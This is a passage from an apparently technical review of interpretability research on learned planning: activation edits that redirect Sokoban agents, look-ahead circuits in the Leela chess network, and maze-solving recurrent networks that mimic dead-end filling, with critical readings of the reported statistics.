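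Bush and colleagues added the vector for NEVER at squares along the short route at every step of the episode. They also added the vector for a direction at one square, either the first square of the agent's long route or the square where the box started, until the agent stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. They edited one layer at a time, and counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with vectors from probes with random weights, scaled to a similar size.

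These are the average success rates, with the standard deviation across five probes in brackets:

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent route, trained probe | 94.6% (0.5) | 90.1% (1.9) | 98.8% (0.0) |
| Agent route, random probe | 33.7% (32.7) | 29.8% (36.8) | 27.8% (37.9) |
| Box route, trained probe | 56.2% (1.4) | 72.7% (1.1) | 80.6% (2.4) |
| Box route, random probe | 31.5% (13.9) | 30.9% (25.8) | 4.1% (5.4) |

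The trained vectors did better than the average random vector in every case, but the random vectors' success rates varied widely. For agent routes in layer 3, their average success rate was 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9, which is possible only if at least one of the five random probes succeeded on roughly 70% of the levels. Any strong disturbance along the short route may make the agent avoid it, and the agent then has only one other route to take. Part of the effect therefore doesn't depend on what the added vectors mean. The cleanest result is for box routes in layer 3, where the random vectors almost never worked.

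The success rates are less precise than the small deviations for the trained probes suggest. Five probes trained on the same data should end up with nearly the same weights, so they produce nearly the same edit. The 200 levels are 25 designs in eight orientations each, and they aren't independent, because an edit that works in one orientation will often work in the other seven. If we count each design as one sample, the standard error on a success rate of 80% is about eight percentage points. That is small compared with the gap between trained and random vectors for box routes in layer 3, but not compared with the gap in layer 1.

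Bush and colleagues also found that multiplying the vectors by too small or too large a number lowered the success rate. Adding arrows at more squares of the long route helped when the vectors were weak but hurt when they were strong, probably because several strong edits together take the activations too far from normal.

When they left out the NEVER vectors and added only the arrows, success fell for both kinds of route, but much more for agent routes. They suggest that the network plans the agent's path largely by avoiding squares marked NEVER, and relies less on this for box routes. If so, blocking the short path explains much of the very high success rates for agent routes. The lower rates for box routes are better evidence that the network responds to the direction of the arrow.

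The edits also changed the decoded plan. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, after four steps the arrows followed the short route without the edit and the long route with it. The arrows at the edited squares are weak evidence, because the researchers had added the same vectors there that the probe detects. The arrows further along the long route are more informative, because the network had to produce those itself.

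### Helping the agent solve levels it would fail

Damaging a network can easily make an agent take a worse route, but is much less likely to make it solve levels it normally fails. Bush and colleagues tested this on 200 "Cutoff" levels, which resemble the corridor levels they used to study thinking time. In both, the agent must not push the nearby box onto the target in the corridor's entrance. The agent solved none of the Cutoff levels without thinking steps, but solved the vast majority when given enough of them.

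The researchers added arrows to the agent's plan instead of giving it thinking steps. One edit put an arrow on the entrance target, as if the agent already planned to walk through it into the corridor. Another put an arrow on the nearby box, pointing out of the way. They repeated the edits at every tick until the box moved. At suitable layers and strengths, each kind of edit let the agent solve levels it otherwise failed.

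The edit to the entrance target is more interesting because the researchers changed the plan for one square and the agent changed what it did with a box on another. A network that only followed the arrow on its current square wouldn't do this. The agent's planned path into the corridor must somehow affect its plan for the box that would block it.

The two edits worked best in different layers. The arrow on the entrance target was highly successful in layer 2, where the arrow on the box did no better than random vectors. In layer 3, the arrow on the box worked much better than the one on the target. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between plans in layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3, and updates box routes in layer 3.

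That is a reasonable guess, but the failure of the box arrow in layer 2 is puzzling, because box edits in the same layer succeeded on 72.7% of the Box-Shortcut levels. Those edits also marked the short route as NEVER, whereas the Cutoff edit was a single arrow. The missing NEVER vectors could explain the difference between the two experiments, even if the layers don't have different roles.

### Resetting what a channel remembers

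A researcher can also remove a plan and see how much worse the agent plays. The simplest way is to replace activations with their average. When Taufeeque and colleagues did this to the outputs h of all three layers at the first tick of every step, the FAR.AI network solved no levels. Doing the same to the cell state c lowered its success rate by only 21%. We can't learn much about plans from either result, because the outputs also carry information about walls, boxes and targets that any player would need.

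They therefore designed an ablation that removes only what a channel has accumulated over time. They ran the network on the previous observation alone, starting from a blank memory. Then, in the original network, they replaced the stored activations of a chosen group of channels with the ones from this run. The edited channels keep whatever the network can compute from one observation in three ticks, but lose anything that took longer to build.

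A channel that marks the targets should hardly change, since targets don't move. If a channel contains a long route, it would lose most of that route, because a path can grow by only a few squares in three ticks.

The results on medium-difficulty levels were:

| Channels reset | Number | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% (±2.8) |
| Random path channels | 37 | 41.3% (±2.4) |
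| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% (±1.9) |

The paper gives these as percentage drops from the original network. If these drops are relative, the network still solved about a third of the levels with all its path channels reset, compared with 77% normally. So the agent can solve many levels with a plan that is never more than a few ticks old, or with whatever plan information survives in the other channels.

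The comparison between the two groups of 37 matters most because it rules out the explanation that resetting more channels simply does more damage. The path channels evidently contain most of the long-lived information the agent needs. The design also removes one concern about how Taufeeque and colleagues sorted the channels, which is that some path channels, such as L2H17, mostly mark targets. The network can recompute the targets from one observation, so losing them shouldn't contribute much to the drop.

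The comparison is still biased towards the path channels. Of the 37 other channels, eight mark targets, boxes or the agent, and eight contain the next action. The reset would leave these 16 largely unaffected even if they were essential to the agent, because the network can recompute them quickly. If the remaining 21 channels, which are unlabelled, caused the whole 10.5% drop, each would account for about 0.5 points, compared with 1.1 for each of the 37 randomly chosen path channels. The effects of resetting individual channels may not simply add up, but the unlabelled channels may contain more of the network's long-term memory than the comparison suggests. A fairer test would compare resetting those 21 channels with resetting 21 randomly chosen path channels.

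Taufeeque and colleagues are confident that the unlabelled channels affect the agent's moves only through the short-term path channels, because several of the short-term channels predict the next move with an AUC above 99%. But accurate prediction doesn't establish this, just as a perfect probe for channel b didn't show that the network used b. They could test the claim by holding the short-term channels fixed, changing the unlabelled ones, and checking whether the agent's move ever changes.

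The ablation also doesn't show what information was lost. It would erase a map of dangerous squares that took several moves to build, just as it would erase a route. To test whether the channels contain directions, researchers have to change those directions and see where the agent goes.

### Changing the next move

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used their probes to change individual moves on the hard Boxoban levels. They used a more precise edit than Bush and colleagues, and report that they needed it to see any effect on these levels. For a probe with weights p and activations h, they made the smallest change that raised the probe's output p · h to a chosen level α:

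h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) × max(0, α − p · h)

If the output is below α, the edit adds just enough of p to the activations to raise the output to α. Otherwise it leaves them unchanged. With p = (0.5, 0.5), h = (−1, −1) and α = 1, the output is −1 and ‖p‖² is 0.5, so the edit adds (2, 2) and gives (1, 1), as in the second row of the first table. The intervention also sets the logits of the other directions, and of the class for no visit or push, to zero.

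They tried different values of α and used 30 for the box probe and 10 for the agent probe. They then recorded how often the agent did what the edited probe output specified:

| Probe | F1 | Average success | Best-case success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to be pushed | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to be filled | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

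The table shows that decodability poorly predicts whether an edit will work. The probe for the next box has a slightly higher F1 than the probe for the agent's direction, but edits with the next-box probe hardly ever work. The network may not use information about the next box to choose its moves, or it may use it in a form that the probe's weights don't match.

For the best-case column, the researchers tried all three alternative directions in each position and counted a success if any of them worked without creating an obvious deadlock. They introduced this measure because the agent tended not to follow box edits that would make the level unsolvable, such as pushing a box against a wall that it would later have to move away from.

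That resistance would suggest that the network checks an edited plan against the rest of the board. But the best-case scores alone are not evidence that deadlocks explain the failures, because allowing three attempts would raise the success rate even if deadlocks played no part. If each attempt worked independently 7.1% of the time, at least one of three would work 20% of the time, almost exactly the reported figure for the agent probe. The same calculation for the box probe gives 87%, slightly above the reported 82.5%.

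In their 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the channels directly. They took 10,000 transitions from ordinary Boxoban levels, changed the activations in a group of channels according to their labels, and counted how often they could make the agent take an alternative action:

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Pooled-next-action channels | 99.7% (±0.2) |
| Grid-next-action channels | 98.9% (±0.4) |
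| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% (±1.9) |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% (±2.1) |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% (±2.1) |
| For comparison: 2024 box probe, best case | 82.5% (±2.5) |
| For comparison: 2024 agent probe, best case | 20.7% (±0.7) |

The highest scores, near 100%, come from editing the next-action channels, and they are the least informative about planning. These channels copy their direction from the agent-movement channels and are the last step before the final block. Any network must have activations just before its output that determine the move, and editing them will change the move whether or not the network planned. The high scores therefore only confirm that Taufeeque and colleagues labelled these channels correctly.

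The box-movement channels are further from the output, so their 86.3% is better evidence. It shows that the network uses channels that also mark pushes many moves ahead to choose its next push. But the table includes no control in which randomly chosen channels were edited. The maze studies included this control and found that some channels influence moves in ways that their labels don't explain.

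### Are the probes merely predictive?

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude from this table that edits based on their channel labels are more effective than edits with the probes. This may be because the probes found a representation that predicts the agent's behaviour without causing it.

The box results don't support that explanation. The interval for the channels (84.2% to 88.4%) overlaps the one for the probe (80.0% to 85.0%). The difference could still be real, because if both are 95% intervals from independent samples, it is 3.8 points, give or take 3.3. But the probe was tested on hard levels and the later study mostly used medium ones, which could easily account for a few points. In any case, a probe whose edits work 82.5% of the time is clearly not just predictive. Taufeeque and colleagues called the box probe strongly causal in 2024, and in their 2025 paper they also described some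 of the earlier probes as causal.

The channels' advantage therefore comes mainly from the agent's movements, where they scored 53.2% and the probe 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues note that the agent-movement channels affect the agent only when it isn't pushing a box, and that they didn't exclude pushes from the test. If the agent were pushing a box in 40% of the transitions, no edit to these channels could succeed more than 60% of the time, and 53.2% would be close to the maximum. The agent probe probably faces a similar limit, so the limit explains why both scores are low, but not why the probe's is so much lower.

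The gap could arise because the probe's edit doesn't correct for shifts in the channels. Most channels are shifted by a square from the part of the board they describe, and the shift varies between channels. The probe reads the same square in every channel, so an edit along its weights may put the new arrow in the right place in some channels and one square off in others. A researcher who knows the shifts can correct for them by editing the channels directly.

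The probe may also rely partly on box-movement channels, because the agent moves in the same direction as any box it pushes. These channels would help the probe predict the agent's moves during pushes, but would make it less useful for redirecting the agent at other times. Under either explanation, the network uses the information that the probe decodes, but the probe's weights are a clumsy way to change that information.

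The results of Bush and colleagues also count against the idea that probes are only predictive. In their network, edits with the agent probe succeeded 90% to 99% of the time and worked better than edits with the box probe. The FAR.AI network showed the opposite pattern. Bush and colleagues' task was easier, since they built each level around two good routes, edited several squares at once and repeated the edits at every step. Their agent probe also predicts the direction in which the agent arrives at a square, while the FAR.AI probe predicts the direction in which it leaves. Running the same edits on both networks would show whether the networks themselves differ.

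Editing the labelled channels controls the agent in the FAR.AI network better than editing with a probe, especially when the agent is walking between boxes. But finding and labelling those channels required inspecting all 96 by hand, whereas training a probe requires only recorded games, and the probe works nearly as well for box pushes.

### One move or a whole route

Changing an agent's next move is a weaker test of planning than redirecting its whole route, because an agent that represented only its next move would pass the weaker test. A plan includes later moves, so the stronger test is to edit the activations that represent a point many moves ahead and see whether the agent behaves differently when it gets there.

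Bush and colleagues' experiment is closer to this because the agent had to finish the level by the long route. But they kept the NEVER vectors in place throughout the episode, so the agent may have stayed on the long route only because the vectors still blocked the short one.

When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped editing, their agent usually abandoned the worse plan, then formed and followed a better one. When two plans were equally good, though, they could lock the agent into one of them. They suggest the agent abandoned worse plans because they edited activations only at the current square of the box, target or agent, while the activations at other squares still encoded the old plan. The network also keeps updating its plan as it plays, so a single wrong arrow may not last long enough to affect a later move. An edit that fades in this way is weak evidence about whether the agent would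 follow a complete, consistent plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025. They wrote two unfinished routes for the same box into the network's starting memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each stopping two squares short of the target. The network extended both routes to the target, then kept only the longer one. Nothing blocked the shorter route, and the researchers edited only the starting memory, so the stored routes must have affected the final plan. This is the most direct evidence that the network builds on a route already in its memory, but it comes from a single level made for the purpose.

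Similar edits can test whether the network follows a route and how it handles one. Taufeeque and colleagues did this on a larger scale. They made negative activations at walls positive to see whether the network would still abandon a blocked route. In chess, where a plan is harder to draw on the board, researchers have instead copied activations from one position into another.

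## Look-ahead in chess networks

In chess, the opponent replies to each move and may spoil a plan. Studies of chess networks have therefore focused on forced lines, where the opponent has only one sensible reply and the player's next move is already clear. If a network looks ahead, its activations should represent that next move, and disrupting those activations should affect the move it chooses now.

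This work mainly studies Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, a freely available chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search, as AlphaZero does. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network's policy without the search. The policy gives a probability for every legal move after a single pass through the network, and it plays well on its own. A bot that used only the policy of a slightly smaller version reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

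### A network with one position per square

Leela's network is a transformer, the type of network used in language models. It treats the 64 squares of the board like words in a text. Each square has 768 activations, which 15 layers update in turn. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which move information between squares. Each head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares, which set how much information one square receives from the other.

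In the network's last step, the score for a move depends only on the activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves at the squares those moves involve, and designed their experiments around this guess.

Unlike the Sokoban agents, this version of Leela learned by imitating the results of tree searches that an earlier version had run. Its task was to reproduce in one pass what the earlier version had found by looking ahead. Learning to look ahead would help with that task, but rules of thumb could produce many of the same moves.

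### Choosing positions that need look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each has a single winning move and a recorded best line for both sides that is at least three moves long. A turn by either side counts as one move, so the player makes moves 1, 3 and 5, and the opponent makes moves 2 and 4.

To remove easy puzzles, they used a much smaller chess network, with 390,000 parameters compared with Leela's 109 million. They kept a puzzle only if

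- the small network gave each of the player's moves a probability of 10% or less;
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%;
- the small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, which suggests that the reply is forced.

This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the total. (The two follow-up studies described below attribute cut-offs of 5% and 70% to this work, instead of 10% and 50% for the small network.)

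In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, where Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. Anyone who overlooked the rook move would think the knight move just loses a knight.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces activations from one input with those from another and measures how the output changes. To use it, Jenner and colleagues needed pairs of positions that look almost the same but have different best moves. They generated a few hundred small changes to each puzzle by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept changes that reduced Leela's probability for the original best move to below 10% while hardly affecting the small network. In the example, the change put an extra pawn on h6, where it could block the rook's check, so White would have given up the knight for nothing.

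The test then has three steps:

1. Run Leela on the original position and record the probability p of the best move.
2. Run it on the altered position and save the activations.
3. Run it on the original position again, but replace the activations at one square in one layer with the saved ones, and let the later layers continue from there.

The effect is the drop in the log-odds of the best move:

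log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

If p falls from 50% to 13%, the log-odds fall from 0 to about −1.9. A large drop means the patched square contained information that Leela needed and that differed between the two positions.

In the early layers, patching h6 has the largest effect, because the two positions differ only there. In the middle layers, h4 becomes important because the rook will land there on move 3, although the square's contents are the same in both positions and the knight move doesn't involve it. In the last layers, g6 matters most, because the network computes the knight move's score from it.

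The same happens across the whole set of puzzles. In layer 10, patching the landing square of move 3 lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered square and the landing square of move 1. Those largest effects averaged 0.55, even though choosing the largest of 61 effects favors the other squares.

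Patching the landing square of move 2 had no similar effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to need much computation. They also suggest that disrupting the opponent's best reply may not make move 1 look any worse. If Black failed to capture the knight, for example, White's move would be no worse.

### Heads that connect later moves to the present one

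If the information at h4 affects the knight move, it has to reach g6 before the last layer. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each attention head separately, and head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than the rest. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights was the one that carries information from move 3's landing square to move 1's. The paper describes this as moving information "backward in time".

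Setting that single weight to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together did much less. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights in total. In most puzzles, though, removing the single weight had an effect smaller than 1.5, so in those the information must take other routes or matter less.

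Other heads seem to compute the consequences of future moves. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose weights match how one type of piece moves. A knight head, for example, mostly links squares that are a knight's move apart. If move 3 will put a rook on h4, the rook heads could pass on information about what a rook there would attack.

To test this, they cut the links leading out of move 3's landing square in the heads for the piece that makes the move. They left the link to the piece's current square intact so the network could still represent the move. These cuts lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Cutting links in the heads for other pieces, or from a random square, had little effect. They used only lines longer than three moves, so there was something left to work out after move 3.

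This result comes closer than any other in the study to showing that the network predicts a plan's consequences, as Bush and colleagues' definition of planning requires. It isn't conclusive, because these heads probably also do simpler jobs, such as tracking what each piece currently attacks.

### The chess probe

The way L12H12 links two squares suggested a design for a probe. It takes the activations h₁ at move 1's landing square and compares them with the activations h_y at each square y:

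score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h₁)

The learned matrices U and V reduce 768 activations to 32 numbers, and the probe predicts that move 3 will land on the square with the highest score. After layer 12, the probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights. The paper's abstract gives 92% as the accuracy for the whole move, but the chart shows it as the accuracy for the landing square. Jenner and colleagues used a separate probe to predict the square that the piece leaves.

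This probe has about 49,000 weights, compared with 160 for the smallest Sokoban probes, and it is given the landing square of move 1. The copy with random weights shows that the probe can't solve the puzzles from any mixture of information about the board, but it is a weaker control for the possibility that the probe relies on simpler chess knowledge. For example, a trained network might represent every square from which a piece could give check, and the probe could learn to pick the right one. The patching results reduce this concern because they don't depend on a trained probe.

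### What the filtering does to generality

The high accuracy also depends on the choice of puzzles. If the opponent had several good replies, move 3 would vary with the reply, and no probe could predict it so well. Jenner and colleagues chose positions where rules of thumb were likely to fail, and they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

The filtering also favoured sacrifices. Moves 1 and 2 land on the same square in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, usually because the opponent captures the piece that just moved. All the effects were weaker in the remaining 17%, where cutting L12H12's link between moves 3 and 1 had less effect than cutting its 4,095 other weights. The best-identified part of the mechanism therefore seems specialised for sacrifices.

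Critics can accept all these measurements and still doubt that the network is reasoning. A network could learn from many examples that a knight sacrifice on g6 works when a rook can reach h4, and this rule would also make h4 important. In the discussion of *Evidence against learned search in a chess-playing neural network*, a critique on LessWrong, one commenter argues only that Leela's computation has a particular structure, without saying how much of its play is pattern recognition and how much is reasoning. The experiments support that narrower claim. The network stores information about a later move at that move's square and uses it to choose the current move.

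### Looking further ahead

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to moves 5 and 7, using the same network. Move 1 is the one the player is about to make, so move 7 is the player's fourth. Cruz grouped the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Each group's label has one digit per move, and each new square gets the next number. In a 112 puzzle, the opponent captures the piece that made move 1, and move 3 lands elsewhere. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares. In a 122 puzzle, move 3 captures the piece that made move 2.

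The effect of patching the landing square of move 5 depended heavily on the three moves that end the line:

| Moves 3, 4 and 5 | Example | Effect of patching move 5's square |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent captures the piece that made move 3, and move 5 lands elsewhere | 11223 | Strong |
| All three land on different squares | 11234 | Moderate |
| Move 5 captures the piece that made move 4 | 11233 | Weak |

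Move 3 showed the same order, with the strongest effect in 112 puzzles and the weakest in 122 puzzles. The order held only roughly for move 7.

Cruz charts the sizes of these effects and describes them in words. In the 1123456 group, patching move 7's landing square had an effect that was "non-negligible but relatively small". A probe for that square was only slightly more accurate than one trained on a network with random weights. Cruz concludes that move 7 is probably near the limit of the network's look-ahead. The evidence for look-ahead to move 5 is good in some types of position, but the evidence for the seven-move figure that summarises the study is weak.

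L12H12 also seems to work over these longer distances. In 11223 and 11234 puzzles, it carries information directly from move 5's square to move 1's. Cruz suggests that the head responds to a pattern of moves wherever it occurs in the line, so the network may have learned one mechanism that works at several distances. Some groups, including 12334, don't fit the pattern. Cruz derived the pattern from these same results, so it needs testing on new puzzles.

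The mechanism also differs between positions. Head L12H12 matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while head L12H17 matters more in lines that don't. In 3-move puzzles of the 122 and 123 types, no single head had a strong effect.

Probes could decode the opponent's moves quite accurately, although patching their squares had little direct effect. In 12345 puzzles, move 4 was harder to decode than move 5. This would be surprising if the network worked through the line one move at a time, because move 5 depends on the opponent's move 4. The network may instead represent the opponent's replies in a form that is harder for these probes to decode.

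### Two lines at once

Jenner and colleagues tested only the best line in each position, so their results don't show whether the network also looks ahead along alternative lines. Cruz looked for positions where Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and gave the reply and follow-up to each a probability of at least 70%. The two first moves had to land on different squares, as did the two follow-ups. Cruz excluded checkmates, since the network handles them differently. Only 609 of about four million puzzles qualified.

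Patching the landing square of B's follow-up often made A more likely, and vice versa. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network compares the longer-term consequences of several lines.

Part of this effect arises because the network converts the scores of all legal moves into probabilities that add up to 1. If A and B have equal scores and all other moves have negligible probability, A and B each have a probability of 50%. A patch that lowers B's score by 1 without changing A's score raises A's probability to 73%.

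The result shows that the network represents both follow-ups and that each supports its own first move, which goes beyond what Jenner and colleagues found. It doesn't show that the network compares the lines before the final conversion into probabilities. Cruz found that L12H12 carries information back along each line separately, with no sign of links between the lines. Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of search requires an evaluation of where each line leads, which Cruz didn't isolate. Cruz says the study can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

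The four groups that Cruz charts were also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles each. In at least half of the puzzles, Leela rated one of the two moves noticeably higher than the other, which may have reduced the effects.

### Puzzles that middle layers solve and later layers lose

In the studies so far, the network mostly found the right move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) looks at positions where the network chooses the wrong move even though one of its earlier layers had the right one.

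The logit lens shows what move the network would choose if it stopped at a given layer. Reading layer 10, for example, involves setting the outputs of all later layers to zero, keeping the steps that rescale the activations, and applying the network's own policy output. Unlike a probe, this requires no training. The resulting policies improve with depth. In a tournament between them, with each policy playing its preferred moves, the rating was 1,082 after layer 10, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the whole network.

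In a "forgotten" puzzle, an earlier layer ranks the correct move first but the final output doesn't. In one example, the winning rook sacrifice has a probability of 88% after layer 10 and 61% after layer 13, but only 12% in the final output, where a safer rook move has 40%.

Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles from the Lichess set that met filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, compared with 23,601 that the network solves. They also required the full network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. Meeting this requirement shows that the network can continue the winning line, but not that it had looked ahead to those moves.

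An earlier layer could also be right by luck. In one puzzle that Sandmann and colleagues traced layer by layer, early layers favor simple captures, and captures make up 77.9% of the correct moves in the forgotten set. The team therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on forgotten puzzles to check whether look-ahead had contributed to the right answer.

The tests gave similar results on forgotten puzzles and solved puzzles. Patching move 3's landing square had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. Under a criterion that compares this effect with that of patching random squares, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles tested. Probes identified move 3 with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

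They also tested whether the earlier solution depended on look-ahead. They took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and layer 13, the next to last, still ranked the correct move first. They then cut particular attention weights and counted how often the move lost first place at that layer:

| Weights cut | Correct move lost first place |
|---|---|
| L12H12's link from move 3 to move 1 | 29.9% |
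| All 4,095 other weights in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The largest other weight in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| The same link in both L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |

Beyond showing that look-ahead is present, these results show that in a substantial minority of the puzzles, layer 13 ranked the correct move first only because of information from move 3. Sandmann and colleagues regard the percentages as lower bounds, because the information could also reach move 1's square by other paths. That is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how many of the other puzzles look-ahead helped to solve. Their broader claim that the network computes the solution and then discards it is well supported only for some forgotten puzzles.

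### Why a working mechanism can lose

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the activations it receives, so several mechanisms can push the score of the same move in different directions. Here is an invented example that ignores the rescaling between layers:

| Contribution to the score | Sacrifice | Quiet move |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 1 | 1 |
| Look-ahead | 2 | 0 |
| Final layer | −3 | 0 |
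| Total | 0 | 1 |

With these totals, the sacrifice has a probability of 27%, and the network plays the quiet move. Removing the look-ahead contribution lowers the sacrifice's total to −2 and its probability to 5%, a drop of 2 in log-odds. The experiment correctly shows that look-ahead affects the output, but it doesn't determine the move. In a real forgotten puzzle, cutting L12H12's link from move 3 to move 1 reduced the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

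This differs from the gap between values and choices that Luo and colleagues found in language models, where edits along the probe's direction had little effect. In Leela, the look-ahead information shifts the output towards the right move, but something else has a stronger opposing effect.

Sandmann and colleagues think this is a learned preference for safe play. In the forgotten set, 87.3% of the solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last layer's attention step, so the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately, must displace it. They also used Stockfish 8's scores for king safety and threats to measure which kinds of move each layer favours. Late layers gave more weight to the player's own safety and less to attack.

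To test this explanation, researchers edited the activations after layer 13 to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. The edit raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4% on a set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, and it recovered 71.7% of the solutions in the separate set of forgotten puzzles. Random edits of the same size had much less effect.

This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures. But besides restoring lost solutions, the edit also let the network solve 34.4% of the ordinary puzzles that no layer had solved before. Making the network more aggressive helps with puzzles in general, since the winning moves are often captures, checks or sacrifices. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether a link with these types of move could explain the effect, and three of their four safety measures still worked better than that link predicted.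 They don't claim to have found exactly how the network implements the preference.

The training objective doesn't seem to cause these failures. On the forgotten puzzles, the search used in training gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the network would have learned to play the solution if these positions had occurred in training. Caution presumably helps in ordinary games, and the network also applies it in rare positions where caution is a mistake.

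### How the network scores a line

Leela also has a value output, which estimates the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. It might seem an obvious place to look for the score of a foreseen line. Sandmann and colleagues recorded its average win probability before and after the correct move:

| Puzzles | Before the correct move | After the correct move |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 75.6% |
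| Solved | 63.0% | 88.6% |

In forgotten puzzles, the value output recognises most wins once the correct move is on the board, but not before. One might conclude that the network hadn't foreseen where the line leads. But a value depends on the policy, and this policy probably won't play the winning move. Sandmann and colleagues averaged the win probabilities after every legal move, weighted by how likely the policy was to play it:

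V(s) ≈ Σ π(m) V(s after m)

This gave 23.0%, close to the network's direct output of 21.6%. The policy assigns the winning move an average probability of only 16.9%, so even a certain win after that move would add less than 17 percentage points.

The value output therefore estimates how the game will go given the network's own choices, rather than the score of the best line alone. It could be low even if earlier layers encoded the win. Researchers could test this by reading a value from those layers, or by checking whether the activations at move 3's square differ between winning and failing lines.

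The Leela studies show that the network represents future moves and that these representations affect its current move, and they identify some of the attention heads involved. They don't explain how the network finds those moves, scores a line, or compares one line with another. In the much smaller FAR.AI Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues could examine the weights that extend a route and those that suppress it.

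## How kernels extend, stop and prune plans

Probes, channel maps and edits show what a network's activations contain on the levels that researchers tested. The weights are the same on every level, so a kernel that passes an arrow one square to the right on one level does the same calculation on all the others, including levels that nobody has tested. If researchers can work out what the kernels do, they can explain how the network builds a plan and predict where it will fail.

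### A maze network that fills in dead ends

A simpler network shows why such an explanation is worth having. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, trained recurrent convolutional networks to solve mazes. Each network received a picture of a maze and had to produce a picture of the same size in which only the route from start to goal was white. It learned from solved mazes instead of rewards. Internally, it ran the same block of layers r again and again:

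φₙ = r(φₙ₋₁, x)

φₙ stands for the activations after n rounds and x for the picture of the maze, which the block receives again in every round so that it is still available in later rounds. During training, Bansal and colleagues first ran the block for a random number of rounds, then trained the network to reach the solution from the resulting activations within a further random number of rounds. This discouraged the network from learning steps that work only in, say, round five. After training on 9×9 mazes alone, the network solved 201×201 mazes with high success rates when it ran for more rounds.

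The training mazes had no loops, so there was only one route between any two squares. A procedure called dead-end filling solves such mazes. In each round, it fills in every open square that has just one open neighbour, apart from the start (S) and the goal (G):

```
maze            after round 1   after round 2
S  .  .  .  G   S  .  .  .  G   S  .  .  .  G
#  .  #  .  #   #  .  #  #  #   #  #  #  #  #
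#  .  #  #  #   #  #  #  #  #   #  #  #  #  #
```

After two rounds, only the route is left. The procedure suits a convolutional network because each square's update depends only on its neighbours, and a larger maze just takes more rounds. The Alignment Forum post *understanding mesa optimization using toy models* describes a recurrent maze network that seems to work this way. Images of the activations in *NeuralSolver* (2024) suggest that a maze solver with a different design also starts from the dead ends.

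Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested this idea on one of the networks that Bansal and colleagues had trained. They used mazes with loops, which dead-end filling gets wrong. Every square of a loop has at least two open neighbours, so the procedure leaves the whole loop in its answer. Across 143,000 mazes with various sizes and numbers of loops, the network's output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including the wrong answers. Few other procedures would make the same mistakes, so this is much better evidence than accuracy on ordinary mazes, which many procedures can solve.

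In the training mazes, the start was always at a dead end. When Knutson and colleagues let the start have several open neighbours, the network's accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 1.00 to 0.72, and it was lower the more neighbours the start had. Dead-end filling still solves these mazes, so the network uses a different procedure that usually gives the same answers.

Knutson and colleagues also trained new networks on mazes in which each wall had a 1% chance of being open. These networks were much better than the earlier ones at mazes with loops. Adding more loops to the training mazes raised overall accuracy further but made the networks worse at solving mazes larger than those in training. The researchers couldn't match the new networks' outputs to any known procedure.

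Comparing outputs can't rule out a failure on an untested kind of maze. The weights determine what the network does when the start has two open neighbours, so someone who understood them could have predicted the failure. No one has explained the maze network's weights, but Taufeeque and colleagues have partly explained the Sokoban network's.

### From gates to kernels

The first section gave the last two steps of the DRC's update, which combine four gates. Each gate is itself the result of applying kernels:

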